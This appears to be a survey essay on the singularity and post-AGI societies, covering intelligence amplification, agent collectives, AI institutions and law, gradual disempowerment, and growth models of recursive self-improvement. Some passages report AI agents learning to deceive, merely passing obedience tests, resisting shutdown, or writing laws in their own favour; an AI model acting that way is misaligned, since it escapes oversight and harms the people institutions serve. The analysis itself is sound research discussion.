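In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his essay, Vinge (1993) used the term *intelligence amplification* for people becoming more capable through better computers, better networks and closer connections to both. He thought this route would be easier than building a superhuman machine from scratch, because evolution has solved the hardest problems in human brains and engineers would only have to add to them. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

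His suggested projects were mostly modest. A program could display a hard mathematical search as a landscape, so that a person could guide it by intuition. Office networks could treat a group of people and software as a "combination organism", with something like rules of order to keep meetings on topic and separate the members' expertise from their egos. He thought the internet was advancing fastest, and that people vastly underestimated it. Direct links to the brain would be harder. A connection of 100 bits a second would already help stroke victims, but sending a million bits a second through the optic nerve would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes.

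Vinge also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer. Such teams later did very well for some years. Then the programs improved until a human partner could add almost nothing, and the best player is now a program playing alone. Partnerships that work well today in other kinds of work may also be temporary. They may turn out differently, though, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while in other work people usually have to decide what counts as success.

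Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but he couldn't convince himself that it was. Amplified individuals might become "a rather sinister elite", and because humans have evolved to see competition as deadly, a machine designed from scratch might be less dangerous than an amplified human.

### The argument from earlier explosions

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next intelligence explosion to occur among eight billion people and, eventually, trillions of AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals with little supervision. They argue that the usual picture of the singularity, in which one enormous mind improves itself, is almost certainly wrong. In their account, people and agents would work together in changing combinations called "centaurs". One person might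 direct a hundred agents in the morning and share a single AI adviser with a thousand colleagues in the afternoon.

Evans and colleagues draw their main evidence from history. They argue that primate intelligence grew with the size of the group and not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate over longer periods than any one participant could. A Sumerian scribe who recorded deliveries of grain didn't need to understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. Evans and colleagues see language models as the next step, because these models learn from what people have written to one another.

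The primates are an awkward example because research links their larger groups to a larger neocortex, which means that individual brains grew too. The later steps relied on social organisation partly because nothing else could change quickly. The Sumerians could invent writing but not redesign their brains, whereas AI systems may be able to do both. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems have rapid access to their own code and hardware designs, so improvements to individual minds could matter much more than they did in human history.

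Developers now train AI models partly by having people rate their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and conclude that nobody could supervise billions of agents that way. Human societies rely on defined roles rather than on everyone being virtuous. A trial can go ahead because the judge, the lawyers and the jury each have a defined role, and a different judge can take over without anyone redesigning the court.

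Evans and colleagues want similar institutions for AI agents, modelled on courts, markets and bureaucracies, and want these institutions to check one another. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, while a court's AI might examine whether the government's risk assessments were constitutional. This would work only if the auditors and the systems they audited had different faults. If both ran on the same model, the auditor might miss the discrimination it was supposed to find.

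### How a group can disagree with its members

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues treat cooperation among many AGIs as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. The AGIs might form group agents, such as a company with no human staff, whose beliefs and aims differ from those of its members. This idea comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, and a committee of three is enough to illustrate it. Suppose that the committee should build a factory only if demand is high and construction is cheap:

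| | Is demand high? | Is construction cheap? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two questions and acts on the answers, it builds a factory that two of its three members oppose. If it votes directly on the factory, it rejects the project even though a majority thinks each condition is met. A forecaster who knew every member's opinion would still need to know the voting procedure to predict the committee's decision.

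Groups can also do work that no member could do alone. An AGI with limited working memory could pass parts of a problem to others. A developer could train one specialist on many lifetimes of simulated experience, copy it a million times and halt the copies when demand fell. Specialisation also frees resources. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt and farm for his food. A collective that reinvested the resources it saved could support more specialists, who might save still more, though Genewein and colleagues don't know how important this loop would be for AI.

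Agents could divide up work through a market, bidding for tasks and computing time. The prices would reflect information that no single agent had, and the market as a whole might then solve problems in ways that none of its members understood.

Central direction is the main alternative, but human organisations can use only so much of it because people absorb information slowly. Suppose a million employees each send their chief executive a 500-word report. At 250 words a minute, without sleep, she would need nearly four years to read them. Companies therefore add layers of managers, who summarise the reports and lose much of the detail. If eight people report to each manager, an organisation of a million needs about seven layers. An AGI in charge might read and answer every report itself, so it could manage without most of those layers. Employees with different aims might still lie in their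 reports, but copies of a single agent would have less reason to.

### Why more agents may not be more intelligent

Adding agents helps only with some kinds of work. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, a million agents can finish it at most ten times faster than one.

Communication also takes time. Suppose that each agent spends 0.1% of its time keeping up with each of the others. The useful work that n agents do is then

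W = n(1 − 0.001(n − 1))

Ten agents do the work of 9.9, but five hundred do the work of only about 250, and adding more agents after that reduces the total. At 1,001 agents, communication takes up all their time. Faster communication would raise the limit, and so would layers of management, which is partly why large organisations have managers.

A group of near-identical minds also has less to offer one another. Suppose that n equally accurate agents estimate the same quantity and the group takes the average. If r is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the group is only as accurate as k independent agents, where

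k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even with a correlation of 0.1, a million agents are no better than ten independent ones. Copies of one model would probably be much more correlated than that.

Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a group of near-identical language models can achieve more than its size alone would explain. They note that the "specialists" in today's groups are often the same general model with different instructions, so the gains often come from working in parallel. Those gains can still be large when the work is easy to divide and check. For example, a million copies can look for security flaws in a million different places, and anyone can check a flaw that one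 of them finds. But the copies might be little better than one at deciding whether to publish the flaw, because they share blind spots and that decision is harder to check.

### Three possible societies

Genewein and colleagues compare their vast collective of near-identical minds to the Borg in *Star Trek*. Their alternatives to this collective are the market of diverse specialists and Hutter's virtual world.

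The near-identical minds would have little to quarrel about and could share what they learned almost immediately. But they might all believe the same persuasive falsehood, and a person who couldn't share memories at their speed would have no obvious job. Agents in a market would make more varied mistakes and spend more effort on contracts and disputes, but people would have the clearest role there because they could sell whatever they still did well. The inhabitants of Hutter's world would need physical resources mainly for computing, so people would matter to them as long as people controlled the power stations and chip factories.

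A real society might combine these forms. Most firms today, for example, run on instructions internally but trade with one another. Genewein and colleagues think the useful question is which form would arise in which situation, and how people could influence the result.

### Designing a market and its institutions

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, uses the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. A sandbox's *permeability* is the extent to which it and the human economy can affect each other. A completely sealed sandbox would be useless to people outside it. But agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people would often be too slow to intervene, and safeguards would have to be in place beforehand.

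For example, suppose a bidding war among agents multiplies the price of computing time by a hundred. If the agents can spend freely outside the sandbox, a hospital might be paying the new price within minutes. A limit on how much money could cross the boundary each hour would give people time to react. It would also delay useful trades, so the designers would have to decide how much delay to accept for the added safety.

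*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a much longer list of institutions. The list comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that any viable society must obtain resources, pursue collective goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Human societies meet these needs mostly through economies, governments, communities with shared norms, and institutions such as schools and families. Each of these four systems has the same four needs internally, which makes sixteen institutions. A political system, for instance, needs an administration, an executive, a legislature and some source of legitimate authority.

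Ruan then divided each institution into four functions and looked for all 64 in the services around OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents. Ruan found evidence in public documents of at most 19% of them, or about 12. Most of these were technical infrastructure, and no institution coordinated with any other. A society of software might not need everything on Parsons's list, though. The list includes kinship, and agents that reproduce by copying files may have no use for families.

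Ruan acknowledges a more serious problem, which is that Parsons assumed societies tend towards integration, whereas agents under competitive pressure may learn to deceive and may treat every institution as an obstacle. The sixteen institutions are therefore a specification for designers, not a forecast of what agents would build for themselves.

### What the law would do with agents

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to obey or break laws, use them and eventually write them. His first example is a start-up whose founder uses agents instead of hiring staff. One copies data from websites, another searches patents for product ideas and a third writes forecasts for investors. They might breach a website's terms, steal an invention or commit fraud. The law doesn't recognise them as persons, so it is hard to say who is responsible.

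Superintelligent agents would need contracts to buy data or license a patent, and they might want a court's help if a seller failed to deliver. AI agents can't sue, but they could ask a person to act for them, and several websites already let them hire people. A Brazilian city also used AI to draft a law in 2023.

Punishing an agent would be difficult. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at the law as a "bad man" would, caring only about what happens if he breaks it. For an AI agent, the consequence might be losing its assets or being deleted. But developers may be reluctant to build in penalties that cost them money, people may be unable to shut down an agent more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether the threat would deter it. Kolt prefers an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a healthy legal system use the law as a standard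 for judging their own conduct. An agent that did this would respect a law's purpose as well as its wording, but it might look the same as an agent that had only learned to pass tests of obedience.

Agents that wrote laws could write them in their own favor, for instance by relaxing the rules on their own financial transactions. If the same model drafted, interpreted and enforced a law, it might make the same error at every stage. New rules might appear faster than people could read them, or require precautions that only a machine could take. Even perfect enforcement could do harm, because people sometimes get an unjust law changed by breaking it.

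The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI agents some private rights, partly to make people safer. An agent that can own property and enforce contracts has something to lose from a conflict, and a court can fine it. Kolt warns that the policy could backfire, as it sometimes has with corporations. The law recognised them as legal persons, and some became powerful enough to shape the law against the public interest. Agents with rights might likewise become harder to govern.

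### Comparative advantage and orangutans

People might keep a place in such a society by trading, if comparative advantage made it worthwhile for the agents. Suppose that in an hour an AI agent can produce 1,000 designs or 100 meals, while a person can produce one design or one meal. The agent gives up ten designs for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person trades a meal for five of the agent's designs, the person gets five designs for an hour's work instead of one, and the agent gives up five designs for the meal instead of ten.

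But the agent can make five designs in 18 seconds. If ordering the meal and checking that it is edible takes longer than that, the agent is better off cooking for itself. Comparative advantage also assumes that each side keeps its own land and equipment. If agents are cheap to copy and kitchens are scarce, another agent could offer far more rent for the kitchen than the person earns by cooking in it.

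The objection to relying on trade is that superintelligent agents might treat us roughly as people treat orangutans. Orangutans can do things that people can't, such as living in the treetops, but people rarely need those things and orangutans can't negotiate. Companies that clear their forests usually have nothing against them and want the land. A law against theft would not prevent this treatment, because the agents could gradually buy everything that people need to live.

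Unlike orangutans, people can negotiate and sign contracts, and they will write the first laws that agents live under. If there were many agents of similar strength, each might also want to protect property in general, because a rule that let it take people's land could let a stronger agent take its land. But the agents might protect only one another's property. European settlers in North America enforced one another's land titles while they took land from the people already living there.

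Trade can also harm a party that is bad at judging offers. People already take out loans they regret, and an agent that understood them well could find many more such bargains. People could hire an AI adviser to warn them, but the adviser would have to know what was good for them and care about it. The appeal of relying on trade was that nobody would have to build such a machine.

### When institutions no longer need people

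People could lose their place in society even if no agent tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people's work. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

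A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody needs her work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If machines did the work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. Companies that insisted on human approval for every decision would fall behind those that didn't. Employers also have to follow minimum-wage and safety laws when they hire people, but few equivalent rules when they use AI. Students might stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, so employers would need the machines sooner. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens, and the companies could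 spend part of their profits on influencing the government and public opinion.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control less and less of the economy. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the share that people control fell from 100% to 2%, they would have twice as much as before, but machines would control the other 98%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. If the price of land rose tenfold in the same example, people with twice the income could afford only a fifth as much of it. Many governments in history treated people terribly, but even they needed people to work, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. A government that relied on machines for work might not have that limit.

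This is a serious problem for the comparison with a courtroom. Evans and colleagues value institutions in which roles matter more than the individuals who fill them, and a court of that kind could carry on after machines had replaced the judge, the lawyers and the jury. They say people will remain members but don't explain what would keep them there. Ruan's design has a similar weakness. It requires a society's values to govern its politics, and its politics to govern its economy, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect growing economic power to change the politics and the values.

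### Whether people could stop it

People could still live on their investments, as Hanson expects, or governments could tax the machines and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people comfortable. But a government would have to enforce the ownership of shares and collect the taxes, so people would have to keep control of it even though it no longer depended on them.

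*gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this kind of reply a shell game. Someone worried about the economy hears that the state will regulate it, and someone worried about the state hears that culture will restrain it. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all three institutions would be losing their need for people at the same time.

Oil-producing countries are a partial test. Some governments that live on oil revenue give their citizens little say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remains one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from taxing workers. But Norway still needs people to run its hospitals, schools and oil platforms, so its case doesn't show what would happen if machines did all of that.

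*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different part of the argument. Accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. But millions of unemployed voters might elect a government that restricted AI, and companies might cut their research budgets if customers could no longer afford their products. A backlash could stop the process while elections still controlled the government, but might not twenty years later.

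Researchers discussed these problems at a workshop on 14 July 2025. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Joe Carlsmith revisited whether cooperative agents could survive competition with agents that cared only about growth. Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe on how technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a game-theoretic model in which states could keep those protections under certain conditions, such as when only two states are competing. That exception is narrow if many states or companies are competing.

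Richard Ngo assumed that future beings would be very unequal and looked for relationships in which inequality does no harm. His example was parents, who have enormous power over small children and mostly use it for the children's benefit. But evolution gave parents strong reasons to care, and children eventually grow up. Jacob Steinhardt proposed writing many examples of AI systems behaving well, so that later models would learn from them as children learn from fables. If this worked, machines might look after people without needing them, which the institutions described in *Gradual Disempowerment* fail to do.

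David Duvenaud, who helped organise the workshop and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thought historical comparisons had been useful and that the main forces shaping the future were "not a total mystery". He also told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible scenario in which human interests are respected after AGI. He worried that holding a workshop might give the impression that experts had the problem under control.

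## The case that growth will not run away

Hutter's insiders, Bostrom's singleton and the markets of superintelligent agents all require machine intelligence far beyond ours, and in most accounts it develops quickly. Sceptics doubt that capable machines would change the world quickly. Many also doubt that machines could keep improving one another at an increasing rate. These doubts are separate, since a laboratory could own very capable machines that hardly anyone outside it used.

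### A technology that spreads slowly

In a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose largest effects will take decades to arrive, as electricity's did. They divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. A better language model is an invention, building a useful legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. They think recent progress in generative AI has been mostly invention, with some innovation and very little diffusion.

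Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors. Many owners began by replacing one large steam engine with one large motor, and kept the belts and shafts that carried its power around the building. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. A hospital with a program that diagnosed better than its doctors would also have to make changes to benefit fully. It would need trials, insurance, new job descriptions and someone legally liable for mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk, Narayanan adds that there is a big gap between models and products, and that tests of a model don't measure whether the products are useful.

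So far, the economic evidence supports those who doubt that growth will run away. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

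*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The argument from slow diffusion is also weakest inside the companies that build AI, because a company that trains a better model can give it to its own researchers the same day, without regulatory approval or a sales effort. Institutions might therefore delay changes in hospitals and courts for decades without slowing the models' improvement much. To show that this improvement won't run away, a sceptic needs an argument about AI research itself.

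### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers usually find the easy improvements first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared progress in several fields with the number of people working on it. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every couple of years, as Moore's law predicts, partly because chip companies kept hiring more researchers. Each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

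In an intelligence explosion, this growing difficulty would compete with the growing ability of the machines doing the research. One equation covers both:

dI/dt = k I^p

Here I is the level of intelligence, k sets the overall speed, and p describes how the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached. More capable researchers push p up, and harder problems push it down. If I starts at 1, the solution is

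I = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

except when p is exactly 1, where it is I = e^(kt). With k = 0.5 a year, three values of p give:

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 years | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 10 years | 12 | 148 | |

When p is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last: 1.7 years, then 2.3, then 3.3. When p is 1, every doubling takes 1.4 years and growth is exponential. When p is 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into four years, as in the doubling series.

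After one year, the highest value is only 14% above the lowest, and nobody can measure machine intelligence that precisely. Nobody knows k in advance either, so a forecaster who believed in exponential growth could raise it to 0.575 and match the runaway case at the end of the first year. Even after two years, this forecast would be 3.2, against a true value of 4. By the time the data clearly separated the two cases, most of the four years would have passed.

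### Thorstad against Bostrom

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without enough support. One of his targets is Bostrom, who treated the growth of a machine's intelligence as the effort spent on improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. A *Summary* of Thorstad's paper explains that Bostrom used the record of hardware and software to suggest that machine intelligence had been doubling every 18 months. With constant effort, a steady doubling would mean that recalcitrance was falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. If the machine then took over the work, the effort would grow in proportion to its intelligence. Multiplying the two effects gives p = 2, which is faster than the runaway column in the table.

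Thorstad replies that the doubling was in hardware, not intelligence. Computers have improved exponentially for fifty years, but what they can do has improved much less, so recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, seems to have been rising. Bloom's figures also suggest this, because they show that research effort grew as well.

However, how small the gains look depends on the scale. Suppose that each doubling of a chess program's speed adds 60 points to its rating. A thousandfold speedup then adds only about 600 points, which looks like severely diminishing returns, but it multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 32, because chess ratings are logarithmic. We can't infer from either scale how much faster such a program would do AI research, which is the number that p depends on. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reason to reject Bostrom's estimate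 of p, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

Human population once seemed to be a real example of growth with p above 1. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot predicted in *Science* that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Their reasoning was similar to Good's. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, so their growth slows down. People can talk and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and might grow faster. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

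N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. This corresponds to a p of about 2.01. The typical error was only 7%, and they calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the figures of his time. Time reported the prediction under the heading "Squeezed to Death", which was the fate that the paper foresaw for our great-great-grandchildren.

The formula can be compared with the actual population in the middle of each year:

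| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was at or above a curve that reaches infinity in 2026. A bibliography by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby includes a 1975 article, *Is Doomsday on Target?*, and his own from 1987, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to that date.

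The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. It should have risen from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3.8% in 2000, but it peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.3% by 2000. The population stayed above the formula's prediction for decades after its growth rate stopped rising, because it had started above it. Anyone looking for an intelligence explosion should likewise check whether the growth rate is rising, not only whether the latest system beats the forecast.

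*End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post about the prediction, says it failed because its model left out finite resources. Those limits would have stopped population growth eventually, but they don't explain why it slowed when it did, since birth rates fell first in rich countries with plenty of food. Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s and now have a little over two, largely because they gained better access to education and contraception and fewer of their children died. The feedback loop depended on prosperity leading to more people, but prosperous people chose to have smaller families. Even if they hadn't, pregnancy and childhood take too long for a population to double in a few weeks, as the formula eventually required.

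The paper also gave an uncertainty of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was never a serious forecast. The formula described two thousand years well but was useless outside that period. Extended backwards, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

An AI feedback loop would not depend on people wanting children. Companies can spend revenue on chips and run artificial researchers on them within months, so the link from wealth to more researchers, which broke in the 1960s, might hold. But companies would still need a reason to keep buying chips, and the loop could break elsewhere.

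### What three growth modes can show

Hanson reads the same history as three modes of exponential growth, with sudden jumps between them. In his account, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Such a series of steps can look very similar to von Foerster's smooth curve when the early data are poor. But it doesn't reach infinity at a finite date, because growth within each mode has p = 1.

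The jumps made growth about 280 times faster and then 60 times faster. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson uses roughly this argument to support his forecast of monthly doublings.

Two jumps are very little evidence for a pattern. If the sizes of such jumps follow a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and these two are a fair sample, a standard calculation gives an 80% chance that the next jump will make growth between 2 and 7,700 times faster. The doubling time would then be between 7 years and 17 hours. Even this range depends on the assumptions that another jump is coming and that it will have something in common with the others. Hanson's modes are good evidence that growth can speed up, because it has done so at least twice, but they are almost no evidence of how much faster it would get.

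### Experiments that have to wait

The time it takes to raise a child limited von Foerster's loop, and research has delays too. Adding researchers can't make a doubling happen arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) illustrates this with a robot factory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they know what to try next.

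The order of the work can matter more than the number of researchers. Suppose that the results of experiments follow a bell curve and that researchers keep the best one. The best of ten experiments is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9 above it. Now suppose that the researchers run ten rounds of ten experiments, with each round building on the winner of the last. If the gains add up, they reach about 15 standard deviations with only a hundred experiments. In this example, a million artificial researchers who all start at once do worse than ten who can wait for results.

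Trammell uses the term *parallelization technology* for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as a better simulator or software that coordinates teams of agents. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual models of an explosion are unaffected. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology being researched, the explosion still happens, but later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Nobody has measured which of these cases applies to AI research.

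He still thinks that automating research will probably produce an explosion. Artificial researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and they won't leave to start a rival company. He regards their similarity today as a severe limitation, but developers might eventually make them more varied than a human team. They could also become better at choosing experiments, and so need fewer rounds of them. His argument is mainly about timing, which matters because society has to adapt.

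Experiments also need computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for testing ideas.

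### Measuring the loop

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate something very close to p for AI research. Better algorithms affect the search for further ones in two ways. They usually leave harder problems behind, but they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. In simplified notation,

p = a + bc

where a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on further progress, b is the percentage by which a 1% gain in AI capability speeds up the improvement of algorithms, and c is the percentage by which 1% better algorithms raise capability. Suppose that a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 1. Then p is 0.9, and progress slows down unless companies keep adding people and chips. If AI takes over more of the research and b rises to 0.7, p becomes 1.1, and progress accelerates without any additions. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for this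 condition. It need not last, because a, b and c can all change.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that a model needs algorithms about 15% more efficient to score one point higher, and that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year. An extra 15% of effort therefore yields algorithms about 15% more efficient. A one-point gain is enough to produce the next one only if the better model makes research at least 15% more productive.

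In a survey, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high but use it as a generous estimate. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is well short of the 15% threshold. To reach it, researchers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

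The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times. Using that estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough. But if Claude only doubled productivity, the gain was about 4% a point, and the loop is too weak on either estimate. Because the result changes within the range of published figures, the calculation can't settle the dispute, though it does show what companies should measure.

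Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet but seems to be getting stronger. The companies' own figures fit the claim that it is getting stronger. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, and that each person produces eight times as much code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how chatbots that supplied short snippets gave way to agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a test of research decisions in which an Anthropic model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.

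The share of OpenAI's research computing power used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher went from using almost no AI in February 2026 to using about $600 worth a day by late August. He guessed that the steep rise at the end came when staff got access to a new model.

Most of these figures measure effort or activity. A researcher who uses $600 of AI a day may be making much faster progress, or may be running agents that mostly repeat one another's work. Lines of code are also a poor guide to research progress. If writing code takes 40% of the time on a project and a machine does it instantly, the project finishes only 1.7 times as fast. The test of research decisions is closer to what b measures, but we can't tell from the number of comparisons won how much sooner the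 next model will arrive.

### Easy apples and expensive chips

Forecasts based on early gains may also overestimate later ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. Many observers think that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If the robot couldn't climb, a farmer who extrapolated from its first morning would overestimate how much of the orchard it could pick.

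Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt". If two steps in training a model each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by half but no further, even if AI makes that step free. AI is more likely to help with steps where it can check its own results quickly, such as making existing software run faster, than with designing new kinds of model. AI might therefore become superhuman at improving test scores while progress on broader abilities continues at the old rate.

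Money is another limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of about 1.5, better algorithms about 3 and higher spending about 2.5. If spending started at $100 billion a year and kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $950 trillion in ten years, several times world output. Unless AI makes the economy grow enormously, spending growth has to slow within a decade. Some algorithms that work well at large scale may also bring little benefit at smaller scales.

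Voters and officials could slow growth sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Thorstad's argument doesn't require any particular obstacle to be decisive, because the feedback loop can fail at any of several points.

### How far the sceptics' case reaches

In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill discuss the paper in which they made these calculations. They don't think the evidence for any of the bottlenecks is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

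A feedback loop that is too weak to cause explosive growth by itself might still do so in combination with others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software helps to design chips, and better chips run more software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effects outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

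The result depends heavily on that condition. Software research is not fully automated today, and the simulation doesn't show when it will be. But the model does offer a reply to the many sceptics who assume that the historical returns in one field will stay the same after machines replace the researchers. Better chips could increase the number of artificial chip designers, which they did not do for the human designers Bloom studied.

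The absence of a visible acceleration is also only weak evidence that growth will not run away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If each infected person infects more than one other, an outbreak grows, even if there are only a dozen cases. Similarly, if an improvement to AI leads to a larger improvement in the next generation of models, the process amplifies itself, even if progress still looks ordinary. Progress can also be very fast without self-amplification, because companies are spending more.

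A strange society of machine minds might arise without a runaway increase in intelligence, since factories can copy themselves without becoming more intelligent. In their review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek find, as Hanson does, that automating all production would dramatically raise economic growth. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself to raise growth that much.

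Cheaper computing could have a similar effect. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload is falling by about three quarters each year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. This would be ordinary exponential progress, without an explosion or better models.

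## How far a weaker mind can predict a stronger one

Vinge used a comparison with animals to suggest that a weaker mind can't foresee what a stronger one will do. We would face this problem even without runaway growth in machine intelligence, because machines would only have to be better than us at the tasks that matter. Chess illustrates the argument more clearly.

You can't always predict the moves of a player who is stronger than you. If you could, you would play equally well by making the same moves in the same positions. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, adds the condition that the game must be too complicated for perfect play, so the argument doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe.

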